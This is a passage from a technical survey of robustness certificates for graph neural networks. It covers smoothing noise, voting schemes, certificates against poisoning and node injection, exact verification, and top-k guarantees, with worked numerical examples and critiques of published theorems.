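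Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested this on Cora-ML with p₊ = 0.001, p₋ = 0.4, and a certificate for three deletions and no additions. Each node then needs a label probability above 96.8%, as the earlier table shows. With a 5% budget, certified accuracy fell below the accuracy of an ordinary neural network that uses only the node features. No edge attack can affect such a network, so it is a natural minimum standard for a certified GNN.

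The smoothed GNN's accuracy stayed the same under this attack. A defender who checked its predictions on nodes with known labels would therefore see nothing unusual, even though many certificates had disappeared.

These results are consistent with the certificates, because the 5% budget allows roughly 80 changes on Cora-ML, including additions, while the certificate covers only three deletions. Certificates computed on the attacked graph are also valid. If a node still has a label probability above 96.8% on that graph, its label is safe against three further deletions. The attack reduces the number of nodes with this guarantee, and some of the remaining certificates may belong to labels that were wrong from the start.

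### Poisoned graphs and features from language models

Evasion attacks change the graph after training, while poisoning attacks change it beforehand, so the GNN learns from false edges. The certificates in this section assume a fixed GNN and therefore do not cover poisoning.

In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) measured how much poisoning attacks reduce accuracy when a language model supplies the node features. A language model can turn an abstract into numbers that reflect its meaning, while traditional features are based mainly on which words it contains. They combined eight ways of producing node features with three types of GNN and tested the 24 combinations on four datasets, using six attacks on edges and three on text.

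One of the edge attacks, Mettack, can add or delete a number of edges equal to 20% of those in the graph. These are the accuracies of a GCN trained on the attacked graph, with the relative loss compared with training on the clean graph in brackets:

| Dataset | Traditional features | TAPE features |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 74.6% (7.9%) | 78.0% (4.6%) |
| Pubmed | 74.1% (14.0%) | 84.9% (8.8%) |
| Products (subset) | 63.8% (3.3%) | 84.3% (1.8%) |
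| Computer science papers from 2023 on (subset) | 51.0% (11.6%) | 71.3% (4.2%) |

TAPE uses GPT-3.5 to explain each text and a smaller language model to turn the text and explanation into features. It reduced the relative loss on all four datasets, but much of its lead in accuracy existed without an attack. On the product network, the lead was about 20 percentage points before the attack and 20.5 after it. The benefit depended on the language model. E5-Large, with only 300 million parameters, did about as well as TAPE against this attack. But on Pubmed, a GCN with features from the much larger LLaMA-2 lost 16.9% of its accuracy, more than a GCN with traditional features.

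The language models may have seen the older datasets, including the correct labels, during training. Ma and colleagues included the papers from 2023 onwards to reduce this problem, since many of the models were trained on earlier text. They also deliberately added test data to one language model's training data. This raised accuracy under attack but hardly affected the relative loss, so they attribute most of the improved robustness to the features themselves.

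These accuracies apply only to the attacks tested, and a stronger attack could reduce them further. Better features could still help with certification. A GNN that recognizes a paper's field from its text depends less on its citations, so its predictions should change less often when noise adds or deletes edges. More consistent votes would give higher label probabilities and therefore larger certificates.

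## Noise and voting schemes fitted to graphs

Edge-flip noise treats all pairs of nodes alike and requires no assumptions about the base classifier. Defenders often know more, such as which part of a molecule determines its label, or that a GNN passes information only along edges. Several schemes build this knowledge into the noise, while others replace the noise with a fixed division of the graph.

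### Edges that matter unequally

In a molecule, a ring of atoms may determine the label while a side chain hardly matters. A certificate that limits only the total number of changes to the graph must hold even if all of them are in the ring. Osselin, Kenlay and Dong (2023), in *Structure-Aware Robustness Certificates for Graph Classification*, therefore divide the node pairs into groups in advance and give each group its own flip probability. The certificate then has a separate limit for each group, such as one flip in the ring and 20 elsewhere.

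As before, only the attacked pairs affect the likelihood ratio. Suppose the attacker changes r_i pairs in group i, the noise flips each pair in that group with probability p_i, and the noisy graph matches the original on j_i of the attacked pairs. The group then contributes the factor

((1 − p_i) / p_i)^(2j_i − r_i)

and the likelihood ratio is the product of these factors over all groups. There is one region for each combination of match counts, so one flip in the first group and 45 in the second give 2 × 46 = 92 regions. The proof sorts them by ratio and fills them in the usual order.

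Osselin and colleagues tested this on artificial graphs with two parts of ten nodes each. The label depends on whether the nodes in the first part form a ring or are all connected to each other. The second part is random and doesn't affect the label. With flip probabilities of 0.02 in the first part and 0.45 in the second, they certified all 100 test graphs against one flip in the first part and all 45 possible flips in the second at the same time. With the same flip probability everywhere, they could certify all the graphs against only one flip.

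The large budget is possible because a flip probability of 0.45 almost erases the random part. Certifying 45 flips in that part, with none elsewhere, requires a label probability of about 91%, whereas certifying a single flip in the first part requires 99%. But the researchers knew which part was irrelevant because they had built the graphs themselves. They added no noise to the pairs that link the two parts, so the certificate doesn't cover changes to those pairs.

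For the MUTAG molecules, one group contains the pairs of atoms with a bond and the other contains all other pairs, which makes the method comparable to sparsity-aware noise. The method certified some molecules at five combinations of additions and deletions where sparsity-aware noise certified none, and the reverse happened at two. The test set is again tiny, so this is weak evidence of an advantage. The certificate also assumes that the groups stay the same after the attack. A defender who receives only the attacked molecule can't tell which bonds the clean one had, so they can't rebuild the original groups.

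### Whether a message reaches the target

Certificates that count changed words or edges offer little protection against someone who controls a whole node. In a citation network, for example, a paper's author can rewrite the entire abstract.

In 2022, Scholten and colleagues developed randomized message-interception smoothing to defend against such attacks. Their noise deletes random edges and blanks out the features of random nodes. In a GNN, a node's features can affect a target node's label only if they aren't blanked out and a path of surviving edges leads to the target, with no more edges than the GNN has layers. If the attacked features reach the target with probability Δ, then, as with ablated pixels, no label's probability can change by more than Δ, whatever feature values the attacker chooses.

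Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.3 and blanks each node's features with probability 0.6. If the attacked node is a neighbour of the target and no other path connects them, its features reach the target in a fraction Δ = 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of noisy graphs. A label with a probability of 80% then keeps a probability of at least 52% under attack. If the attacked node is two steps away along a single path, Δ falls to 0.4 × 0.7² = 19.6%, but a second, separate path of the same length raises it to 29.6%. The certificate therefore depends on where the attacked node is, unlike certificates that count only the number of changes.

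This approach relies on how a GNN passes messages but not on its weights, so it works for any message-passing network. It doesn't work for a model in which every node takes input directly from every other node. The base classifier also has to label nodes correctly when many edges and features are missing.

### Noise on some nodes, and injected nodes

Blanking protects against any change to a node's features. Hierarchical smoothing, which Scholten and colleagues introduced in 2023, can keep more of the information when an attacker can change the features only by a limited amount. It chooses a random subset of the nodes and adds noise only to their features.

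Suppose the method chooses each node with probability 0.9 and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the chosen nodes' features, and an attacker changes one node's features by a vector of length σ/2. The attacked node gets no noise in 10% of the noisy graphs, and the base classifier could return a different label on all of them. If the label's probability was 95% before the attack, it loses 10 percentage points in the worst case. The remaining 85 points come from the 90% of graphs in which the node gets noise, so the label's probability among those graphs is 85/90, or 94.4%. The Gaussian bound lowers this to 86.3%, so the label's overall probability after the attack is at least 0.9 × 86.3%, or about 78%.

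With noise on every node, the guarantee would be 87%. Leaving some nodes clean therefore weakens the certificate for a given label probability, and it helps only if the cleaner graphs make the base classifier more accurate and its votes more consistent.

Attackers can also inject new nodes, such as fake accounts. Node-aware bi-smoothing (2024) deletes each node, along with its edges, with one probability, and each remaining edge with another. Its certificate is measured in injected nodes and assumes a limit on the number of edges per injected node. In *AGNNCert*, Li and Wang tested it with a limit of five edges and deletion probabilities from 0.7 to 0.9.

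If the node-deletion and edge-deletion probabilities are both 0.9, an injected node with five edges keeps at least one of them in at most 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or 4.1%, of noisy graphs. In the other graphs it is isolated and has no effect on the target. Even if the label wins every vote, this bound can certify it against at most 16 injected nodes, because with 17 the chance that all of them are isolated falls below one half. If both probabilities are 0.7, the limit is two.

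The stronger noise removes almost all of the graph's edges. A real edge remains only if the edge and both its nodes avoid deletion, which happens in one noisy graph out of 1,000 when the deletion probability is 0.9. On Cora-ML, that leaves an average of about eight of the 7,981 edges, so the GNN has to rely almost entirely on each node's own features.

### Many predictions under one attack

A separate certificate for each node assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget against that node. But an attacker who wants to change many labels has to use the same set of edge changes against all of them. Collective certificates use this to bound how many labels one attack can change.

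Suppose a graph has 200 nodes, each changed edge can affect the labels of at most ten of them, and a label is safe unless at least two changes affect it. An attacker who changes ten edges can affect labels at most 100 times in total, so at most 50 labels can change and at least 150 are safe. The certificates for individual labels each cover only one changed edge, so they guarantee nothing against ten.

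A collective certificate guarantees how many labels stay the same but not which ones. Computing it also requires searching over all the ways an attacker could combine changes, which usually means solving a large optimization problem. The certificate helps only if each change can affect a limited part of the graph. Noise that adds many random edges can connect distant parts of the graph, so one change may affect almost any node. A collective certificate from 2024 covers injected nodes.

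### Cleaning the noisy graphs

On Cora-ML, adding each missing edge with probability 0.1 creates about 394,000 false edges, and the smoothed classifier then labels fewer than half the nodes correctly. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the heavy noise because it allows larger certificates, and tries to counter its effects in two steps.

The first step cleans each noisy graph before the GNN processes it. Linked papers tend to have similar features, so the method scores every pair of nodes by similarity. The simplest score divides the number of words two abstracts share by the number of distinct words across both. Other versions learn the score from the training graph. The method then deletes edges between the least similar nodes and adds edges between the most similar unconnected pairs. To decide how many edges to remove and restore, it estimates from the noise settings how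 many false edges the noise added and how many real ones it deleted. Because the scores depend only on the features, the method computes them once and reuses them for every noisy graph.

As in denoised smoothing, the cleaning step counts as part of the base classifier, so the certificate for sparsity-aware noise still applies.

On Citeseer, a citation network with six classes, cleaning raised accuracy without an attack from 14.7% to 70.9%. With the second step included, certified accuracy against 20 added edges rose from 14.7% to 72.6%. The uncleaned model had probably stopped responding to its input, since its accuracy was below the 16.7% expected from random guessing and did not fall under attack. On Cora-ML, Lai and colleagues report a relative gain of 437.1% in accuracy without an attack, so the starting accuracy was below 19%. The cleaned models are clearly useful at this noise level,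 but the percentages compare them with models that had failed. An uncleaned model at its own best noise level would be a fairer baseline.

### Filtering the votes

The second step discards votes in which the GNN has low confidence and returns the label with the most remaining votes. This takes almost no extra computation. Lai and colleagues' theorem applies the usual worst-case formula to each label's share of the remaining votes, and they present the theorem as valid for any filter.

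A small example shows that it isn't. Take edge-flip noise with β = 0.7 and an attack on one pair of nodes. Suppose the filter discards the votes from 95% of the noisy graphs. Another 4% vote for label A, and the attacked pair has its original status in all of them. The last 1% vote for label B, and the pair has the opposite status in all of them. A has 80% of the remaining votes, more than the 78.6% required for one change, so the theorem certifies it. But the attack multiplies the probability of the graphs that vote for A by 3/7 and the probability of those that vote for B by 7/3. A falls from 4% to 1.7% of all noisy graphs, B rises from 1% to 2.3%, and the smoothed classifier switches to B.

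The formula fails because an attack can also change which votes pass the filter. One safe alternative is to count each discarded vote as a vote for an extra label, "none", and apply the ordinary certificate to shares of all the votes. In the example, A's share is then 4% instead of 80%, and the method correctly does not certify A.

The figures that depend on the filter, including the 72.6% on Citeseer, are therefore unproven. So is the 19.6% gain in certified accuracy that Lai and colleagues report for the image benchmark CIFAR-10, where they used only the filter part of the method. The cleaning step doesn't have this problem.

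### Votes without sampling

GNNCert (2024) replaces random noise with a fixed division of the graph. It assigns each edge to one of T groups by applying a hash function to the numbers of the edge's two nodes. The function's output looks random but is always the same for the same input. Each group forms a subgraph with all the nodes but only that group's edges. The base classifier labels every subgraph, and the label with the most votes wins. Adding or deleting an edge changes only one subgraph, so it can change at most one vote.

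The certificate follows from the vote counts. Suppose label A has n_A votes, its strongest rival B has n_B, and the attacker can change m votes. In the worst case, all m move from A to B, which leaves A with n_A − m and B with n_B + m. A still wins if

n_A − m > n_B + m

so m must be less than half the gap between them. If A also wins ties, m can be exactly half the gap. With 22 votes for A, 6 for B and 2 for other labels, eight changed votes produce a tie at 14. The certificate therefore covers eight edge changes if A wins ties and seven if B does.

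Dividing the edges among 30 subgraphs resembles noise that deletes each edge with probability 29/30. Under that noise, eight added edges could change a label's probability by at most 1 − (29/30)⁸, or 23.8%. With 30 fixed subgraphs, they could change at most 8 of the 30 votes, or 26.7%. The fixed division therefore loses little robustness, and it needs only 30 runs of the base classifier and no confidence level.

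GNNCert classifies whole graphs and certifies against changes to edges or node features. AGNNCert also classifies single nodes and certifies against an attacker who changes edges, nodes and features together. Of its two versions, the edge-based one divides the graph as GNNCert does, so an injected node with 100 edges could change up to 100 votes.

The node-based version treats each edge as two one-way edges and puts all the edges that leave a node in the same subgraph. Each node can then send messages in only one subgraph, so injecting a node, deleting it or changing its features can alter at most one vote for any other node's label, however many edges it has. A changed edge affects two subgraphs, but each of its endpoints receives a different message in only one of them, so the change also alters at most one vote for each node's label.

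This argument doesn't protect a node against changes to its own features. Every subgraph used for node classification contains the target node with all its features, so changing those features can change all T votes. The theorems in *AGNNCert* don't exclude this case. The omission matters in practice because the paper's main example is a fake user who edits their own profile to avoid detection.

Li and Wang compared AGNNCert with bi-smoothing for attacks that inject nodes:

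| | Bi-smoothing | AGNNCert, node-based |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | 99% confidence | Certain |
| Attacks covered | Injected nodes with up to five edges each | Changed edges, and injected, deleted or altered nodes with any number of edges |
| Runs of the base classifier | 50,000 | One per subgraph |
| Time to certify Cora-ML | 28 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Time to certify PubMed | 17 hours | 43 seconds |

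The node-based version also had much higher certified accuracy than bi-smoothing, while the edge-based version had about the same. The voting lowers ordinary accuracy slightly. On Cora-ML, for example, a GCN scored 73% without a defence, 70% with the edge-based version and 68% with the node-based one. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, accuracy fell from 72% to 68%, and running the classifier took 107 seconds instead of about one.

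For node classification, Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% against 200 changes. Certifying a node against 200 changes requires a lead of at least about 400 votes, and therefore at least that many subgraphs. If Cora-ML were divided into 400 subgraphs, each would have about 20 edges for 2,810 nodes. Almost every node would be isolated, and the GNN would have to label it from the node's own features, as it does under the heaviest bi-smoothing noise.

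### Poisoned training graphs

All these certificates assume that the attacker acts after training. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers an attacker who changes the training labels, the edges, or both before training. The method extends an earlier one for images, which divides the training data into groups, trains a separate model on each group and takes a vote. Each changed label or edge can affect only one model, so the vote-margin condition applies again. The method uses no randomized smoothing, and its guarantee holds with certainty.

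Splitting the training data among many models and having them vote works well on images because there is plenty of data. With 1,000 models, the earlier method certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels. Graph datasets have far fewer labels. Cora-ML has 843 training labels in the experiments, so 80 models get about ten each, and the vote's accuracy drops to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single GCN trained on all 843 labels. Dividing the edges causes a similar problem, since with more than 50 groups the subgraphs have almost no connections left.

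Gosch and colleagues fill the gaps in each model's data with artificial labels and edges. To add labels, they spread the model's few known labels along the edges to nearby nodes, train a GNN on the result, and add its most confident predictions as further labels. To add edges, they train a GNN, connect pairs of nodes that it confidently puts in the same class, and train a second GNN on the fuller graph. They do this separately for each model, and the models share none of the data that an attacker might have changed, so one poisoned label or edge still affects only one model, however much artificial data it leads to.

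The additions typically brought accuracy without an attack back to between 70% and 80%. They also make it practical to use many more models, which matters because k models can certify at most k/2 changes. The experiments used 800 models to defend against edge changes, so they could certify at most 400 changes.

The paper also compares its structure certificates with the minimum standard mentioned earlier, the accuracy of a network that uses only the node features, which was 74% on Cora-ML. Simply dividing the edges gave lower accuracy even without an attack. PGNNCert, a 2025 certificate against poisoning that divides graphs much as AGNNCert does, also fell below the standard on every dataset tested. Gosch and colleagues exceeded it using the artificial edges. They didn't test AGNNCert, but its 70% certified accuracy against 200 changes should be compared with the same standard, because a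 features-only network might do as well.

The certificate assumes clean node features, since the hash function uses them to assign labels and edges to groups. The artificial data helps only if linked nodes usually belong to the same class. In tests on generated graphs, the benefit began when about 60% of edges connected nodes of the same class and was strong above 70%. For attacks on labels and edges together, the smaller citation networks could support only about ten models, and the method certified hardly any nodes against even one change.

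Nobody yet knows how far the true robustness exceeds these certificates. Gosch and colleagues designed an attack against a single GCN and applied it to the vote of 800 models, but it had little effect. An attack designed for the voting method might do better, though they describe building one as an open problem.

### Using the model's weights

Every method so far changes the classifier to certify it. Exact verification keeps the original GNN and uses its weights to determine whether an attack exists. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) turns this question into a set of equations and inequalities. Each edge the attacker may change has a yes-or-no variable that records whether it is changed, and constraints describe the attack budget and the calculation in each layer. The final constraint requires some other label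 to score at least as high as the current one.

A solver then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. If it proves that none exist, the prediction is safe against every attack within the budget. If it finds some, they describe an attack that works, or at least produces a tie. A failed smoothing certificate, by contrast, doesn't show whether an attack exists.

The difficulty is the number of possible attacks. If an attacker may delete up to three of a node's 20 edges, there are only 1,350 possibilities, and a program could try them all. But if the attacker may add three edges from that node to any of 2,700 others, there are more than three billion. Liu and colleagues reduce the work by starting with only the last layer and allowing its inputs to take any value within calculated limits. If no attack succeeds even then, the node is safe and the search can stop. Otherwise, the program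 adds the constraints for the layer before it and searches again.

Their tool, GNNev, handles networks that combine neighbours' messages by sum, maximum or mean, and allows both added and deleted edges. The only earlier exact tool of this kind that they know of supports only sums and deletions. GNNev was faster on node classification and competitive on graph classification.

The number of constraints and variables still grows with the network and with the number of nodes that can influence the prediction. Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Smoothing and voting need only the base classifier's outputs, so their calculations don't become harder as the network grows, although each run of the network takes longer.

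## Which parts of the single-label certificate carry over unchanged

The single-label proof has five parts: the noise, the worst-case bound, the decision rule that compares labels, the estimate of the label probabilities, and the proof of tightness. The top-k certificate keeps the noise but replaces the decision rule. The graph certificates do the reverse, so the two extensions can be combined to certify top-k predictions under edge changes with very little new mathematics.

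| Part of the proof | Top-k, Gaussian noise | One label, edge changes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Kept | Replaced with noise that adds or deletes whole edges |
| Worst-case bound | Kept, and also applied to groups of rivals | Argument kept, formula replaced |
| Decision rule | Replaced: l must beat the average of a group of rivals | Kept |
| Estimation | Adapted: a bound for every label, each with error chance α/c | Kept |
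| Tightness | Exact, with a new proof | Exact except for ties, with a new construction |

The worst-case bound works in nearly the same way on graphs as it does under Gaussian noise, although the formulas look different. In the Gaussian bound Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), the inner function finds a flat boundary with a share p of the noisy copies of the clean input on one side. The outer function measures the share of noisy copies of the attacked input on that same side. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that their greedy bound for edges does the same with two Poisson-binomial distributions instead of two normal ones. The only difference is that the number of flipped pairs is a whole number, so the boundary usually falls inside a region of graphs with the same count, and the bound has to include part of that region.

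### Replacing one half with 1/(k + 1)

The simplest top-k certificate uses only the worst-case bound on a label's own vote share. Suppose label l still has more than 1/(k + 1) of the votes after an attack. If k rivals each had at least as many votes as l, these k + 1 labels would together have more than all the votes, which is impossible. Fewer than k rivals can therefore match or beat l, so l stays in the top k. For k = 1, the threshold is one half, the usual majority rule.

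Any single-label certificate that gives a lower bound on the label's probability after an attack can also certify top-k predictions. The noise, the bound and the sampling stay the same. Someone who has kept the vote counts from a single-label certificate can compute top-k radii for that label without running the classifier again.

With Gaussian noise, setting the worst-case bound on l's probability equal to 1/(k + 1) gives the same radius as BinoCP, σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_l) − Φ⁻¹(1/(k + 1))). In the earlier Gaussian example with k = 3, this radius is 0.21, compared with 0.26 when the certificate also uses the rival labels' probabilities.

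### The threshold applied to edges

The next calculations apply this threshold to noise on graphs. Like the other combined examples below, they follow from the formulas and are not published results.

Take a GNN that gives a node the label l on 90% of noisy graphs, with edge-flip noise at β = 0.7. The greedy bound gives the share of the vote that l is certain to keep:

| Pairs changed | l keeps at least |
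|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% |
| 2 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 48.7% |
| 4 | 33.2% |
| 5 | 31.0% |
| 6 | 22.6% |

The thresholds for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 33.3% and 25%, so the certificate covers 1, 3 and 5 edge changes. It narrowly fails at two changes for k = 1, where l has exactly half the vote, and at four changes for k = 2, where l has just under a third.

The threshold also works with sparsity-aware noise, where the gain depends strongly on the attack. The table gives the label probability that each certificate requires:

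| Noise | Attack | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge flips, β = 0.7 | 3 changes | 90.6% | 83.4% | 79.9% |
| Deletions only, p₋ = 0.8 | 5 deletions | 83.6% | 78.2% | 75.4% |
| p₊ = 0.001, p₋ = 0.4 | 1 addition | 99.92% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

The last row covers added edges, the hardest kind of attack to certify. If an attacker adds one edge, the noise deletes it in 40% of the noisy graphs. Because this is less than half, a majority certificate requires a nearly unanimous vote, but because it is more than a third, the top-3 certificate requires a smaller share. This advantage mostly disappears with a second added edge, since the noise deletes both in only 16% of the graphs, and the top-3 requirement rises to 99.84%.

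A top-k guarantee is less informative when k is close to the number of labels. Cora-ML has seven classes, so a random list of three includes the right one 43% of the time. MUTAG has only two labels, so a top-2 guarantee is trivial because the list always includes both.

### Adding the rivals' votes

The full top-k argument also works with any noise. Write L(p) for the lowest probability that an outcome can have after the attack if its probability was at least p before, and U(Q) for the highest it can have if its probability was at most Q. The label l stays in the top k if

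L(p_l) > the minimum, over t = 1, …, k, of U(Q_t) / t

where Q_t is again the sum of the t smallest upper bounds among the k strongest rivals. The proof is the one that Jia and colleagues gave for Gaussian noise, since only L and U depend on the noise. Greedy filling gives both.

Suppose the GNN from the last example has seven labels. Label l has probability 0.90, its two strongest rivals have 0.04 and 0.02, and the other four have 0.01 each. If the probabilities are exact, the two methods certify these numbers of edge changes:

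| k | Threshold 1/(k + 1) | With the rivals' votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

Without grouping, the certificate for k = 2 would stop at four changes. After five changes, l keeps at least 31.0%, while the rival at 0.02, considered separately, could rise to 39.1%. But the two strongest rivals together cannot exceed 59.6%, so the weaker one has at most 29.8% and ranks below l.

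With exact probabilities, the full condition never certifies less than the threshold, but with sampling it sometimes can certify less, because the Bonferroni correction lowers the bound on l. Bojchevski and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their two single-label certificates.

The condition even covers methods that use no random noise. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) divides a graph into subgraphs and certifies a label from its lead over the runner-up alone. Suppose an attacker can change m votes, l has n_l votes, and the t weakest of its k strongest rivals have N_t votes together. Then l stays in the top k if, for some t,

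m < (t · n_l − N_t) / (t + 1)

In the earlier example with 30 subgraphs, A has 22 votes and B has six, so A is certified to stay first after up to seven changed votes if ties count against it. Suppose the other two votes go to C and D. A drops out of the top two only if two other labels catch up with it. For B and C, which have seven votes together, this takes at least (44 − 7)/3, or about 12.3, changed votes, so A is certified to stay in the top two after up to 12.

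### Tightness when the noise is discrete

The one-pixel gap in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* comes from assuming a deterministic base classifier, one that always returns the same label for the same ablated image. Jia, Wang and colleagues, like Bojchevski and colleagues, close the gap by allowing the base classifier to use random numbers.

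In the seven-label example with k = 2, we can check whether the limit of five changes is the best possible. After six changes, l may fall to 22.6%. The worst-case classifier has to lift both strong rivals above that figure, and it can give only one of them the noisy graphs that gain most from the attack:

| Arrangement | Rival at 0.04 | Rival at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival at 0.04 gets the best graphs | 57.8% | 10.9% |
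| Rival at 0.02 gets the best graphs | 21.8% | 47.0% |
| A coin toss decides for each noisy graph | 39.8% | 28.9% |

In each of the first two arrangements, one rival stays below l. With the coin toss, both rivals overtake l, so no certificate based on these probabilities can cover six changes. A suitable mixture of arrangements exists whenever the general condition fails, because U rises more and more slowly as the group's probability grows. The condition is therefore tight except for ties, provided the bounds meet the same two requirements as in the Gaussian theorem.

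A deterministic classifier can come very close to the same result on a large graph by using the noisy status of node pairs that the attacker did not change in place of the coin flip.

### Radii in different units

The certified radii do not carry over. Radii of 0.26 in pixel values, 11 changed pixels and five changed edges measure different kinds of attack, and neither the noise nor the top-k step makes them comparable. Converting a radius from one kind of attack to another can be valid but lose most of the guarantee, as happens when the Gaussian certificate is applied to attacks that change only a few pixels.

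The same problem arises when a certificate for added edges is converted into one for injected nodes. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this. The defender first adds isolated nodes to the clean graph, which doesn't affect the other nodes' labels in most GNNs. Injecting ten nodes with five edges each then amounts to adding 50 edges. But if the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.9, all 50 disappear from only 0.5% of the noisy graphs, which is too few to certify that even a unanimous label stays in the top 100. Lai, Zhu and colleagues therefore delete whole nodes as well as edges.

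### Order within the list

The top-k condition does not fix the order of the list, but the older single-label comparison can certify a complete order. If each label on the list stays ahead of the next one down, and the last stays ahead of the strongest label outside the list, nothing changes place. For Gaussian noise, this gives

R = (σ/2) · the smallest gap Φ⁻¹(p_i) − Φ⁻¹(p_(i+1)), for i = 1, …, k

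with the labels numbered by rank. In the earlier Gaussian example, the probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 give radii of 0.105, 0.090 and 0.061 for the three comparisons. The order of the top three is therefore safe under any attack shorter than 0.061. This equals the radius for keeping the same set of three labels, so here the order costs nothing extra. With two nearly tied labels on the list, the radius for the order would be close to zero even if the set were very secure.

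Grouping the rivals cannot enlarge this radius, because a single overtaking breaks the order. Guarantees between the two extremes, such as allowing one swap between neighbours, would need a new argument.

### From yes-or-no answers to a whole partition

The smoothed answers for different pairs of nodes can contradict each other, but they define a proper partition if the communities don't overlap, β = 0.7, and every pair has a certificate for at least one edge change. The votes are then too one-sided for the contradiction in the earlier example with A, B and C. No attack within the smallest certified size among all pairs can change this partition.

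The main obstacle to certifying a whole partition is that every pair of nodes must be certified. One researcher who works with two departments is enough to prevent this if the algorithm assigns them to either department depending on the noise. Sampling is a minor obstacle. With 10,000 noisy graphs, dividing α among all the pairs of nodes in the Email network reduces the largest certifiable attack from 14 edge changes to 11.

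A collective certificate would be a weaker guarantee. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) gives one for GNNs that relies on each prediction depending on only part of the graph. Louvain's modularity score depends on the whole graph, so this approach would probably gain little there. It also wouldn't prevent the remaining answers from contradicting each other.

### Published top-k certificates on graphs

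Four literature searches in October 2026 found one published top-k certificate for graphs, and it is for recommendations. Lai, Zhu and colleagues treat users and items as nodes and ratings as edges. The attacker adds up to ρ fake users with at most τ ratings each. The smoothing removes each user with probability p_n and each rating with probability p_e, then trains a new recommender on each noisy graph, so the certificate covers poisoning.

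The theorem adapts PORE's guarantee that at least r correct items stay among the K recommended ones. All the fake users' ratings disappear from a share p̂ of the noisy graphs, where

p̂ = (p_n + (1 − p_n) · p_e^τ)^ρ

Let p_r be a lower bound on the probability of the r-th strongest correct item, K′ the number of items each recommender votes for, and p₀ the probability that the noise removes the real user or all of that user's ratings. The guarantee holds if, for some group of c among the K − r + 1 strongest wrong items,

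p̂ · p_r > (Q_c + K′ · (1 − p̂) · (1 − p₀)) / c

where Q_c is the sum of the group's upper bounds. This is the general top-k condition again, in the form for several correct labels.

Suppose p_n = 0.9, p_e = 0.5, K′ = 1, K = 10, and three fake users submit ten ratings each. Then p̂ is about 73%. A real user with many ratings remains in about 10% of the noisy graphs. Suppose also that, before the attack, seven correct films each get a vote in 1.2% of all noisy graphs and every other film gets one in at most 0.1%. After the attack, each of the seven still gets a vote in at least 0.87% of the graphs, while any four wrong films average at most 0.78%, so all seven correct films stay on the list.

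Lai, Zhu and colleagues report better certified results than PORE on MovieLens-100k, but their certificate covers only new users, not changes to existing users' ratings.

The searches found no top-k certificate for node labels. Wang and colleagues certify only the top label. They cite the Gaussian top-k theorem, which they helped write, but only as work on adversarial examples outside graphs. The gap may exist partly because the usual benchmarks have so few classes.

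Link prediction would be a more natural use, because programs that predict missing edges normally return a ranked list of candidates. The closest work found is *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025). A knowledge graph stores facts as edges, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and an embedding represents its nodes and relations as lists of numbers. The paper uses Gaussian smoothing and the single-label radius, so its guarantee does not cover added or deleted facts.

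The paper also claims that at high confidence the base and smoothed classifiers are about equally robust, and that the radius therefore applies to both. This is a mistake, because higher confidence makes the estimated vote share more reliable, but the guarantee still covers only the smoothed classifier.
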